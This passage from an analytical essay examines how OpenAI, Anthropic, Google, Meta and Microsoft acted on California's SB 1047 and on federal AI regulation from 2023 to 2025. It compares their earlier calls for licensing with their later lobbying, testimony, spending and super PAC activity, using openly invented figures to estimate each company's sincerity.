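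| | Altman at the Senate, May 2023 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence, which the agency could withdraw | None; the developer files a statement within 30 days after first release |
| Enforcer | A new federal agency | California's attorney general, with a nine-member state board to approve regulations |
| Tests | Safety standards that a model must pass before deployment | The developer designs the tests and must not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
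| Audits | By experts independent of company and agency | By an independent auditor, every year |
| Threshold | Capabilities if possible, otherwise compute | Compute and cost |
| Smaller developers | A different framework | Exempt below the threshold |
| Models of the day | No licence needed | None known to be covered |
| Legal exposure | Clearer liability laws would be good, but no proposal | Penalties, damages and court orders |
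| Whistleblowers | No proposal | Protection for employees and contractors |

The bill was clearly lighter than licensing on prior approval. Wiener (2024) made this point in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, written to a member of Congress who opposed the bill. He called licensing "overly invasive" and mentioned that Altman had recommended it. A licensing agency could have kept a model off the market indefinitely by refusing a licence, whereas under the bill California would have had to persuade a judge to block it.

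However, the bill added legal exposure, which could be worse for a company than having to apply for a license. A licensed company knows in advance what the agency requires. Under SB 1047, a developer could follow its own protocol faithfully, and a court could still find after a disaster that it hadn't taken reasonable care. The whistleblower rules also meant that the state might learn about problems the company would rather have handled quietly. A company could therefore sincerely prefer Altman's scheme to Wiener's, though it would be strange to call Wiener's more burdensome.

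### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI at first took no public position. On 21 August, six days after the amendments, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter headed "oppose". OpenAI (2024) supported the intent behind some of the provisions, especially the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but wanted the federal government to regulate them. Kwon's main reason was national security. He argued that judging whether a model could help make a biological weapon takes expertise that federal agencies have and California mostly doesn't, and that states competing for the few qualified people would spread them more thinly. He also warned of a "patchwork" of state laws and of engineers and entrepreneurs leaving California. He thought states could usefully regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring, or help to build datacentres.

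Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), that the company had not criticised "a single provision of the bill". That is slightly too strong, since Kwon did object to giving the attorney general and a state board responsibility for weapons risks. But he didn't argue that any of the required tests, audits or protocols was impractical, and he asked for no amendment. By Kwon's own account, Wiener's staff had been talking to OpenAI for several months.

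Wiener also responded to the warning that companies would leave California. The bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever its offices were, so moving to Texas would not have exempted OpenAI unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

The federal measures Kwon offered as alternatives were modest. OpenAI had endorsed three bills in Congress: one to give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, one to widen researchers' access to computing, and one to fund AI education. As he described them, none would have required a company to test a model or stopped it from releasing one. He also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Republican Party had promised in July to repeal. OpenAI's letter did not mention the agency Altman had wanted in 2023, which could have taken away his company's licence.

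### Anthropic's letters

Anthropic had been lobbying to change the bill since July. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) cites a Vox report that the company's first letter disappointed safety-focused groups, which had expected it to welcome more oversight. Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood, but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. The company accepted what it called the bill's safety core, which was that developers should have a public safety plan, be honest about following it and have some incentive to make it work. It objected to the state judging the plan before anything had gone wrong.

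Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would write their own plans, and a developer whose defective plan led to a catastrophe would share liability even if a terrorist or other customer had done the damage. The letter argued that courts don't blame a laptop manufacturer when a terrorist plans an attack on its machine, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it, but that an AI developer can train its model to refuse and so has a duty to try.

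The company had practical reasons to distrust detailed rules. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety policy, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. A state office with no experience of building frontier models might do worse and be slow to correct its mistakes.

However, deterrence is weaker when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth. If a company is worth $20 billion and a disaster costs $200 billion, the company can lose at most a tenth of the damage, so it will take too little care. Anthropic would still have let the state act against false statements and imminent catastrophic risks. Even so, its request is hard to reconcile with Amodei's Senate testimony a year earlier, when he wanted new models to pass a rigorous battery of tests before release. In July 2024 his company wanted developers to choose the tests and the state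 to stay out of their content.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave another agency some of its powers |
| Let a court consider the quality of a developer's protocol when judging its care | Added this |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed them |
| Remove a duty on developers and datacentres to publish uniform prices | Removed it |
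| Restrict enforcement before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Restricted penalties, but let the attorney general seek a court order against any violation |
| Remove customer checks by datacentres | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Narrow the protection of whistleblowers and leave out contractors | Kept the wider protection |

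Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if all its requested amendments were made. On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its opposition, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version he had wanted. He wrote that Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this" (Anthropic 2024). He judged the compliance burden feasible for companies like his. His remaining worries included the attorney general's power to go to court before any harm had occurred, which he asked the state to use sparingly.

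Amodei also responded to OpenAI's main argument. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place to handle these risks, but he feared that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time", which could be as little as one to three years for serious misuse. California could meanwhile draw on federal expertise through the US AI Safety Institute's guidance, which the bill required developers to consider.

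Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, never asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. His letter was still much more useful to a governor than silence, because it showed that a developer the bill would regulate could accept it. When Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, it was less favorable toward SB 1047, writing that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier bill.

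### The other companies, investors and employees

Google and Meta opposed the bill more bluntly. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* quotes Google's claim that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Rob Sherman of Meta wrote to Wiener in June that the bill would deter innovation and discourage companies from releasing open-source models such as Meta's Llama. Meta argued that developers would fear being held responsible for what others did with their code. This worry had some basis, because although Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controls, the duty to take reasonable care also applied to altered copies. Kevin McKinley, who handled California policy for Meta, told the Los Angeles Times that the company shared Wiener's goals but that this was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

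Microsoft had endorsed licences for both models and datacentres, but a lobbyist for the company told Lovely that it was officially neutral on SB 1047 and preferred a national law. In 2023 Microsoft had wanted some datacentre operators to know who their customers were, and the bill included such a rule.

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from trade associations. In March, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote that safety was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" (CalChamber, 2024). In September, the chamber asked for a veto and complained of liability "regardless of culpability", which does not fit the bill's duty to take reasonable care (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). TechNet also opposed the bill. According to Lovely, its members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, so Anthropic belonged to a group opposing the bill while negotiating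 over its text.

Investors were the fiercest opponents. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that his bill would put "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" in the way of a competitive industry. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by Y Combinator, warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill at that point threatened perjury charges for lying to the state, not for failing to anticipate misuse. Few of these startups would have spent $100 million on a training run, but many built products on Meta's free models, which plausibly gave them an indirect interest. Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz, which described itself as a champion of "little tech", had a more direct interest because it had invested in OpenAI and one of its founders sat on Meta's board.

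Some people in the industry supported the bill. Elon Musk did, even though his own laboratory, xAI, would have had to comply if it caught up with the leaders. But he was also suing OpenAI, and a company that is behind may welcome obligations that fall on the leaders first, so concern for safety may not have been his only motive. Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter* reported that employees of the three companies signed a letter in favour of the bill, against their employers' positions. A researcher at one leading company told Lovely that colleagues who worked on safety broadly supported the bill and were annoyed by Anthropic's first letter. Evidently, many of the people who worked for the executives shared the fears that the executives had voiced in 2023.

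### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it the next day. The Senate vote was 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Opponents then appealed to Governor Newsom. The R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* describes a joint letter in which R Street and other groups said the bill was still "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" after the amendments. Eight California Democrats in Congress had already urged a veto.

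Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His message opened with a reminder that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom (2024) then gave two main reasons:

- Small, specialised models might turn out as dangerous as the large ones, so a law that regulated only the most expensive could give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill ignored how people used a model. A large system would face strict standards even when it did something trivial, whether or not it was deployed in a high-risk setting.

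These objections would lead to different laws. Acting on Newsom's first reason would mean regulating more companies, including some of the startups whose investors had campaigned for the veto. His other reason resembles IBM's 2023 argument for regulating uses, and the same reply applies, that a developer cannot list in advance what a general-purpose model will do. The threshold was also a compromise between sparing small firms and catching every dangerous model, which any such law has to make.

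Newsom did not adopt OpenAI's central argument. He wrote in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that a state-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, but he wanted it based on better evidence about what AI systems could do. Wiener answered that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and he regretted that the governor's office had not raised these points while he could still change the text. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said that the companies now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers. The veto message cannot show how much the companies' lobbying influenced Newsom, and a governor with no interest in their money might have had the same doubts.

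### "On the table"

The day after OpenAI declared its opposition, two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop AI responsibly. In the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they recalled Altman's testimony and his 2015 promise to Musk to support all regulation aggressively. "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it," they wrote, and said they were disappointed but not surprised.

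Kokotajlo had feared that AI regulation would lead to regulatory capture, but SB 1047 was largely the kind of disclosure law he preferred. He told The Markup that in 2022 he had seen Microsoft release an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal rules required. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led someone to report it promptly.

According to Digital Trends, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the two had mischaracterised the company's position, and the company repeated its preference for federal rules. Altman had asked for a federal agency in May 2023, before Wiener had proposed anything, which is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent this preference to oppose the bill. His plans for an international authority also assumed that national governments would be in charge. A supporter of one national licence can reasonably dislike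 fifty state laws with different tests and deadlines. State lawmakers also lack access to much of the secret information needed to make judgements about biological weapons.

OpenAI could have accepted SB 1047 and kept lobbying in Washington for a federal law, because the bill stated that it would give way wherever federal law preempted it. A Californian law might even have helped that lobbying, since companies that dislike a state rule have a reason to press Congress for a national one. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, and Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote that congressional leaders had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation. Wiener remarked that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks. If Congress had, for example, a 10% chance of passing a comparable law within three years, the most likely result without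 SB 1047 was three years with no such rule.

The defence also fails if it appeals to competition with China. SB 1047 would not have covered a Chinese laboratory that did no business in California, but neither would the federal licence Altman proposed.

Objections to the bill's drafting could have been a better defence. The bill had a vague catch-all category of harm, and it had auditors check whether a company had taken "reasonable care", which courts normally decide. Anthropic raised points like these, got some of them fixed and changed its position, while OpenAI raised hardly any. Kokotajlo and Saunders drew the same contrast, although they disliked some of Anthropic's amendments.

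They went too far in suggesting that OpenAI argued in bad faith. A company's lawyers can honestly believe that a state is the wrong regulator and give too little thought to what happens if no other regulator appears. It is safer to infer that OpenAI preferred to risk having no law than to accept one weaker than its chief executive had recommended.

### How the predictions fared

| Company | Request in 2023 | Conduct on SB 1047 | Closest prediction |
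|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal licences | Praised the aim, opposed the bill, proposed no amendments | Cheap talk, though a sincere preference for federal law remains possible |
| Anthropic | Tests that models must pass | Asked for specific changes, got about half, then gave qualified approval | Sincere, but with weaker demands than in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Licences for models and datacentres | Stayed neutral | Cheap talk, weakly |
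| Google | Oversight by existing regulators | Opposed the bill | None; it had not asked for a rule like this |
| Meta | None beyond voluntary commitments | Opposed the bill | None, for the same reason |

In the earlier calculation with invented figures, a company's opposition to a strong bill lowered the estimated chance that it would support one from 40% to 23%. If the chance that a sincere company would oppose the bill is raised from 40% to 60%, to allow for a real preference for federal rules, the estimate for OpenAI falls to 31%. That is still a clear drop, and OpenAI's next choice on a federal rule should be more informative.

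Anthropic's letter is weaker evidence of sincerity than a plain endorsement would be. If a sincere company had a 60% chance of writing such a letter and an insincere one 25%, the estimated probability that Anthropic was sincere rises from 40% to about 62%, compared with 80% for clear support. Amodei accepted audits, customer checks and whistleblower rules that his company had tried to remove or narrow, so he was not merely waiting until the bill imposed no burden on the company. No one knew at the time whether Newsom would sign it.

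The simplest version of the capture reading fits poorly with how the companies acted. If safety rules protect the largest companies, those companies should have welcomed SB 1047, or at least let it pass. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the startups they were supposedly trying to shut out. Anthropic asked the state to drop the proposed regulator and rely more on courts, but a company hoping to influence an agency should have wanted to keep the regulator and rely less on courts.

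A company could oppose SB 1047 and still want regulation that protected it from competitors. The bill exempted small developers, barred anyone with a financial interest in a regulated company from the board it would create, and put the attorney general in charge of enforcement. Such a company had little to gain from the bill and could hope for a more favorable federal law. Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason for its milder view, since the required protocols resembled the safety policy it had already written. But OpenAI and Google had similar policies and still opposed the bill.

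## How the companies acted on federal rules, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, it said that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate frontier models. By then two senators had been promoting a federal licensing scheme, based partly on Altman's testimony, for almost a year. If OpenAI objected to SB 1047 mainly because it was a state law, it should have been more receptive to the senators' scheme.

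### The licensing framework of September 2023

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May hearing, announced their framework for a law on 8 September 2023, before there was any bill text. The version published by Senator Blumenthal's office proposed an independent body to license developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to limit regulatory capture.

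This was the agency Altman had described to Senator Kennedy, but the senators went further than he had in several ways:

- They gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Altman had wanted licences only for later, more dangerous systems.
- They wanted people harmed by AI to be able to sue, and they wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post, does not protect AI companies.
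- They wanted developers to disclose essential information about their training data and to give independent researchers access to data for evaluating models.

OpenAI could therefore have sincerely wanted a licensing agency while disliking much of the framework. But it is easiest to ask for changes while a framework is still an outline, and a higher threshold would have been an obvious request.

Microsoft endorsed the framework by name. At a hearing on 12 September, its president, Brad Smith, called licensing "indispensable" for high-risk uses, according to Quartz's *US lawmakers want regulations for high-risk AI models* (2023). He compared it to a driving licence and said a company couldn't release a model "until you pass through that gate". In his written testimony, Microsoft also supported the independent oversight body, but said Congress still had many important details to settle. Smith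 also wanted a law requiring developers of highly capable models to run them only on licensed cloud infrastructure. This went further than licensing datacentres, because it would have obliged those developers to buy from Microsoft or another licensed company.

Other companies were less supportive. Kang (2023), in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*, reported that IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office and that the senators could expect resistance from the industry. OpenAI gave the framework no endorsement comparable to Microsoft's, though it had access to lawmakers. Altman had met at least 100 of them by July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023). OpenAI did not reply when the newspaper asked for its position on federal regulation.

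Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). At a hearing in September 2024, he was still calling it a "draft framework", according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. There was never a licensing bill for the companies to support or oppose, so their conduct is harder to judge than it was on SB 1047. American lobbying disclosures have to list the issues and bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took.

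No public evidence shows that any company, including Microsoft, put much effort into turning the framework into a bill. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, a report for TIME, found that companies that publicly welcomed regulation tended to push for light and voluntary rules in closed meetings. His sources were congressional staff and advocates describing the industry in general, so this isn't direct evidence about OpenAI. It is still what one would expect if the companies didn't intend to act on their public calls for regulation.

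### The bills OpenAI endorsed in 2024

OpenAI endorsed the three federal bills that Jason Kwon listed in the letter against SB 1047. The most important concerned the US AI Safety Institute, a small office inside NIST that tested frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Biden administration had created it without a law, so a later president could close it or change its purpose. According to *AI Lobby Expands*, the Senate legislation would have authorised the institute to set national standards and create public datasets. It would also have provided a manager for a national research resource, meant to give academics computing power and data they could not afford.

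OpenAI gave up almost nothing by supporting all three bills. The bill on the institute would have made a useful office more secure, but its standards and tests would have stayed voluntary. The other two would have spent public money on computing and education, which AI companies have good reason to want.

A more generous interpretation is that OpenAI backed the bill as a first step toward licensing. No agency can license models until somebody in government knows how to test them, and in 2024 the institute was the best place to learn. But OpenAI could also have backed the bill hoping that voluntary testing would make licensing unnecessary, and Kwon didn't say in the letter which outcome the company wanted.

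Even these mild bills failed. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, said in May 2025 that the committee had approved seven AI bills the previous year, including one on NIST standards that she had written with Senator Todd Young. The bills then stalled in the last weeks of the session, and she blamed Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's leading Republican, for not being ready to negotiate. Congress could evidently block AI legislation without much help from the companies. The failure of a stricter bill is therefore weaker evidence against the companies, but waiting for Congress is also a poor reason to oppose a state law.

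### What the companies told the White House in March 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration then asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. This let the companies state in writing what they wanted from the federal government, without leading questions from a senator.

OpenAI's submission of 13 March proposed a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government. Participating companies would work with a federal office on national security risks and in return get relief from state laws on frontier models. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier AI. It opposed broad disclosure duties that might reveal trade secrets or help people get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic, which had submitted its proposals a week earlier, didn't ask for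 preemption. It wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build up its capacity to test American and foreign models for national security threats.

| | Preemption of state laws | Testing | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for companies in a voluntary federal partnership | Voluntary, with a federal office | Voluntary sharing with the government |
| Google | Yes, for frontier models | Standards developed with industry | Opposed broad disclosure duties |
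| Anthropic | Not requested | Government should build its own capacity to test for security risks | Channels for laboratories and intelligence agencies to share threats |

None of the three companies asked for licences or for a law requiring models to pass a test before release. This was consistent with Google's earlier position. Anthropic asked for less than Amodei had in July 2023, when he wanted compulsory tests, though it still wanted the government to have a substantial role in testing.

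OpenAI's proposal is the most revealing because it asked for an exchange. Companies would be freed from state laws that could bind them and would accept federal duties they could presumably leave whenever they liked. An advocate of regulation might accept preemption in return for a strong federal rule, but OpenAI proposed no such rule. In August 2024, it had presented federal regulation as a better way to do what California was trying to do. Seven months later, it asked the federal government to overrule California without proposing that it do the same job. This fits the cheap-talk prediction on preemption.

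### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified before the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". Smith also testified, as did the heads of the chip designer AMD and of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. The senators were mostly friendly and wanted to talk mainly about China, electricity and building permits.

Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the European Union and created "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous", and "disastrous" became the most quoted word of the day. Lima-Strong (2025), introducing his transcript for Tech Policy Press, wrote that Altman had said this of proposals requiring developers to vet their systems before release, but the transcript doesn't support that. Altman was rejecting a requirement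 for government permission before release and had no objection to developers testing their own models. Later in the hearing, he told Senator John Hickenlooper that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process.

Cruz had made the question easy to answer, because few witnesses would defend a process that the chairman had just called heavy-handed. Altman may have thought a lighter approval process reasonable, but he didn't say so, and a licence is a form of prior approval. None of the witnesses corrected Cruz's description of SB 1047 as a Californian "DMV for AI model registration" that had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The legislature had passed the bill easily before Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the final text didn't require anyone's approval to release a model.

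In 2023, Altman wanted the government to license systems approaching AGI, but he wasn't sure how far off they were. In his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office. By his own account, the systems he had wanted licensed would arrive by January 2029, less than four years away. He acknowledged that AGI would bring new risks and that its potential depended on its being safe, but he described only OpenAI's own safeguards and did not mention an agency or a licence.

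According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes. Less than nine months earlier, OpenAI had argued against SB 1047 partly by pointing to its support for a NIST institute that would set standards. Altman's disagreement with the other witnesses was narrow. He later explained that he feared standards "being set too early" and was happy for a government body to adopt those the industry had worked out. Smith took much the same view. Under that arrangement, the companies would set the standards and the government would make them official, one of the outcomes critics of licensing had feared in 2023.

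Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said that nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it wasn't and that some policy was good, but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that policy could go too far, with really bad consequences.

Altman gave one concrete example of what he had learned when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI had an in-joke about announcing each new product as "not available in the EU", because of the long process required there before a model could be released. He expected people there to fall some number of months behind. This delay is a real drawback, and he had much more experience of it in 2025 than in 2023. But his example concerned ordinary products, and he had proposed licences to deal with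 models that could help make a pathogen or copy themselves onto other computers. A delay of a few months might well be justified for a model like that.

Smith's reversal was at least as sharp as Altman's, although it got less attention. He had called it indispensable that models be approved before release, but he now agreed with Cruz that "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", because they would slow innovation. Yet at the end of the hearing he said the federal government should lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews and the like". He may have wanted a light federal review that couldn't block a release, which would still be much weaker than the scheme he had supported before.

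### How observers explained the change

Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, wrote that Altman's testimony was "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, when he had mentioned safety dozens of times. She also noted that about half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of powerful AI had left OpenAI by summer 2024, and that nearly a fifth of its employees now worked in sales.

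Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended Altman's good faith two years earlier, now accused him of opposing all meaningful regulation while acting as if AI had no major downside. He took Altman's phrase "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" to mean no regulation at all. He also complained that almost nobody at the hearing had mentioned catastrophic risk, which is nearly right, though Smith did bring up biological and nuclear weapons when he discussed chip exports. Mowshowitz also asked whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems, but that criticism fails because it relied on the mistaken summary of the "disastrous" exchange. His broader criticism doesn't depend on that summary.

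Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, had a milder explanation. The senators had wanted to talk about restraining AI under Biden and about building it under Trump. His main guess was that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood.

Marcus (2025), in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, was harsher. He had sat beside Altman in 2023 and vouched for his sincerity, but now wrote, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He described Altman as phenomenally good at reading a room and telling people what they want to hear. He also disputed Altman's claim to have had no financial stake in OpenAI, because Altman had held an indirect stake through Y Combinator and had owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If Marcus is right, Altman's claim, which Mowshowitz thought in 2023 deserved more attention, was weaker than it looked.

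Wildeford and Marcus both think Altman adapted to his audience, and they differ mainly in how much they blame him for it. If they are right, his 2023 testimony was partly a response to worried senators, and his 2025 testimony was a response to enthusiastic ones. That would give advocates reason to expect Altman to favour regulation again when politicians do, and to have a bill ready.

The change of administration can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's letter of August 2024 no longer mentioned a licensing agency, and Biden was still president then, with the election undecided. Altman may have come to think that regulation was more dangerous than he had supposed. But he didn't explain why his earlier proposal had been a mistake, though no senator asked him to.

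Continuing the earlier calculation with invented figures, suppose an observer thought after SB 1047 that there was a 31% chance OpenAI would support a strong, binding bill. A company that would support one might still dislike prior approval because it prefers liability or audits, so suppose there is a 30% chance that its chief executive would answer Cruz as Altman did, compared with 70% for a company that wouldn't support such a bill. The observer's estimate then falls to about 16%. This time, OpenAI's preference for federal rules can't explain the answer, because Cruz was asking about a federal rule.

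### The ten-year moratorium

At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states couldn't issue comprehensive AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one federal approach with a light touch "sounds great to me". He had told Senator Cynthia Lummis earlier that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be quite bad. Smith came closer to agreeing, saying that "giving the country time" had worked for the internet.

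Within days, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to their budget bill. With some exceptions, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. Congress had passed no federal rules to replace those laws, and the bill contained none. The House passed the bill on 22 May. In the Senate, where budget bills have to deal with federal money, Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funds.

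Cruz, the White House and much of the industry supported the moratorium. The Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass it. OpenAI's position was less explicit. It had asked for relief from state laws in March, and Altman had welcomed a single federal approach in May, but neither statement endorsed a ban on state laws with no federal rule to replace them. Still, OpenAI could easily have opposed such a ban publicly, as Anthropic did.

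In an opinion piece for The New York Times on 5 June, Amodei called the moratorium too blunt an instrument for a technology that was changing so fast. He proposed that Congress instead require frontier developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks and what they do to reduce them. He was willing to let such a federal standard replace state laws once it was in place. This position is close to what the sincere reading predicts.

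Complying would have required little new from Anthropic, which already published most of what Amodei wanted the law to require. A duty to publish is also much weaker than the compulsory tests he had asked for in 2023. But opposing the White House on one of its priorities was risky for a company that wanted government business. In October, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering. OpenAI ran no comparable risk in 2025.

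The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had opposed it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a compromise she negotiated with Cruz. The margin makes the proposal look less popular than it was, because its supporters had no reason to keep defending it once it was clear that it would fail. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, as part of the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump then signed an executive order challenging state AI regulation, as Quartz reported in December.

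In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill of the kind Altman once wanted. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, adds that the Department of Energy would run the programme, that the tests would look for the potential to be used as a weapon and for loss of human control, and that companies that didn't comply would face penalties. The bill addressed catastrophic risk and came from the two senators who had invited Altman to testify in 2023, but no leading AI company campaigned for it. With a hostile White House, it had very little chance of passing, so endorsing it was unlikely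 to leave a company with new rules to follow, but might have annoyed the administration.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied Congress very little in 2023 but heavily by 2025. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, another AI developer, at $610,000 in 2023 and $2.71 million in 2024. Mr-Branding's *Why Are AI Giants Betting Big on Washington* (2025) gives separate figures for OpenAI in those two years, citing the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets.

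| Federal lobbying | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 | About $3 million |
| Larger technology companies | Over $10 million each for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | $61.5 million together | Over $105 million for 11 companies |

The last row covers different groups of companies in different years, so it doesn't show a trend. It also includes lobbying on all subjects, including taxes and privacy, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of it concerned AI. The 2025 total comes from Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), which also reports that the number of lobbyists working on data centres rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025. Much of what people call AI lobbying is therefore about electricity and building permits. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) found that the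 White House's wish to see AI companies succeed had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate frontier models.

These figures are weak evidence of motive, because a company would have to pay lobbyists whether it wanted to pass a licensing law or stop one. The most informative figure in the table is OpenAI's 2023 spending of $260,000, which shows how few resources the company put behind its request for a new federal agency. That amount pays for perhaps one experienced lobbyist. Altman also gave members of Congress a lot of his own time, which was worth far more than $260,000, but he could not draft a bill and find votes for it in those meetings.

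People who wanted stricter rules still had trouble competing. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, compared the experience to explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

Other industries also lobbied on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* analysed payments to outside lobbying firms, but not spending on companies' own staff. Clients paid these firms almost $130 million in 2025 for work that included AI, and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The Recording Industry Association of America paid more than $1 million, and the society that collects royalties for American songwriters paid more than Anthropic did. Both want AI companies to pay for the music they train on. This supports Ball's argument that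 AI companies would have had powerful rivals for influence over any new regulator.

### Leading the Future

Some of the largest sums went into elections. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with commitments of more than $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers said they wanted a single national framework for AI, and the group opposes candidates who support strict state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state bill on frontier models and was running for Congress.

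Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz are among the biggest donors. According to Bloomberg Government, Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. That gift was more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes clear that Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, which critics often wrongly describe as OpenAI's super PAC. An executive may spend his own money on causes his employer doesn't share, and OpenAI's policy staff have since supported some state safety bills in California and, in 2026, asked Congress for compulsory evaluations before deployment. Anthropic, by contrast, used company money when it gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who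 favour AI safeguards, so that gift is evidence about the company itself.

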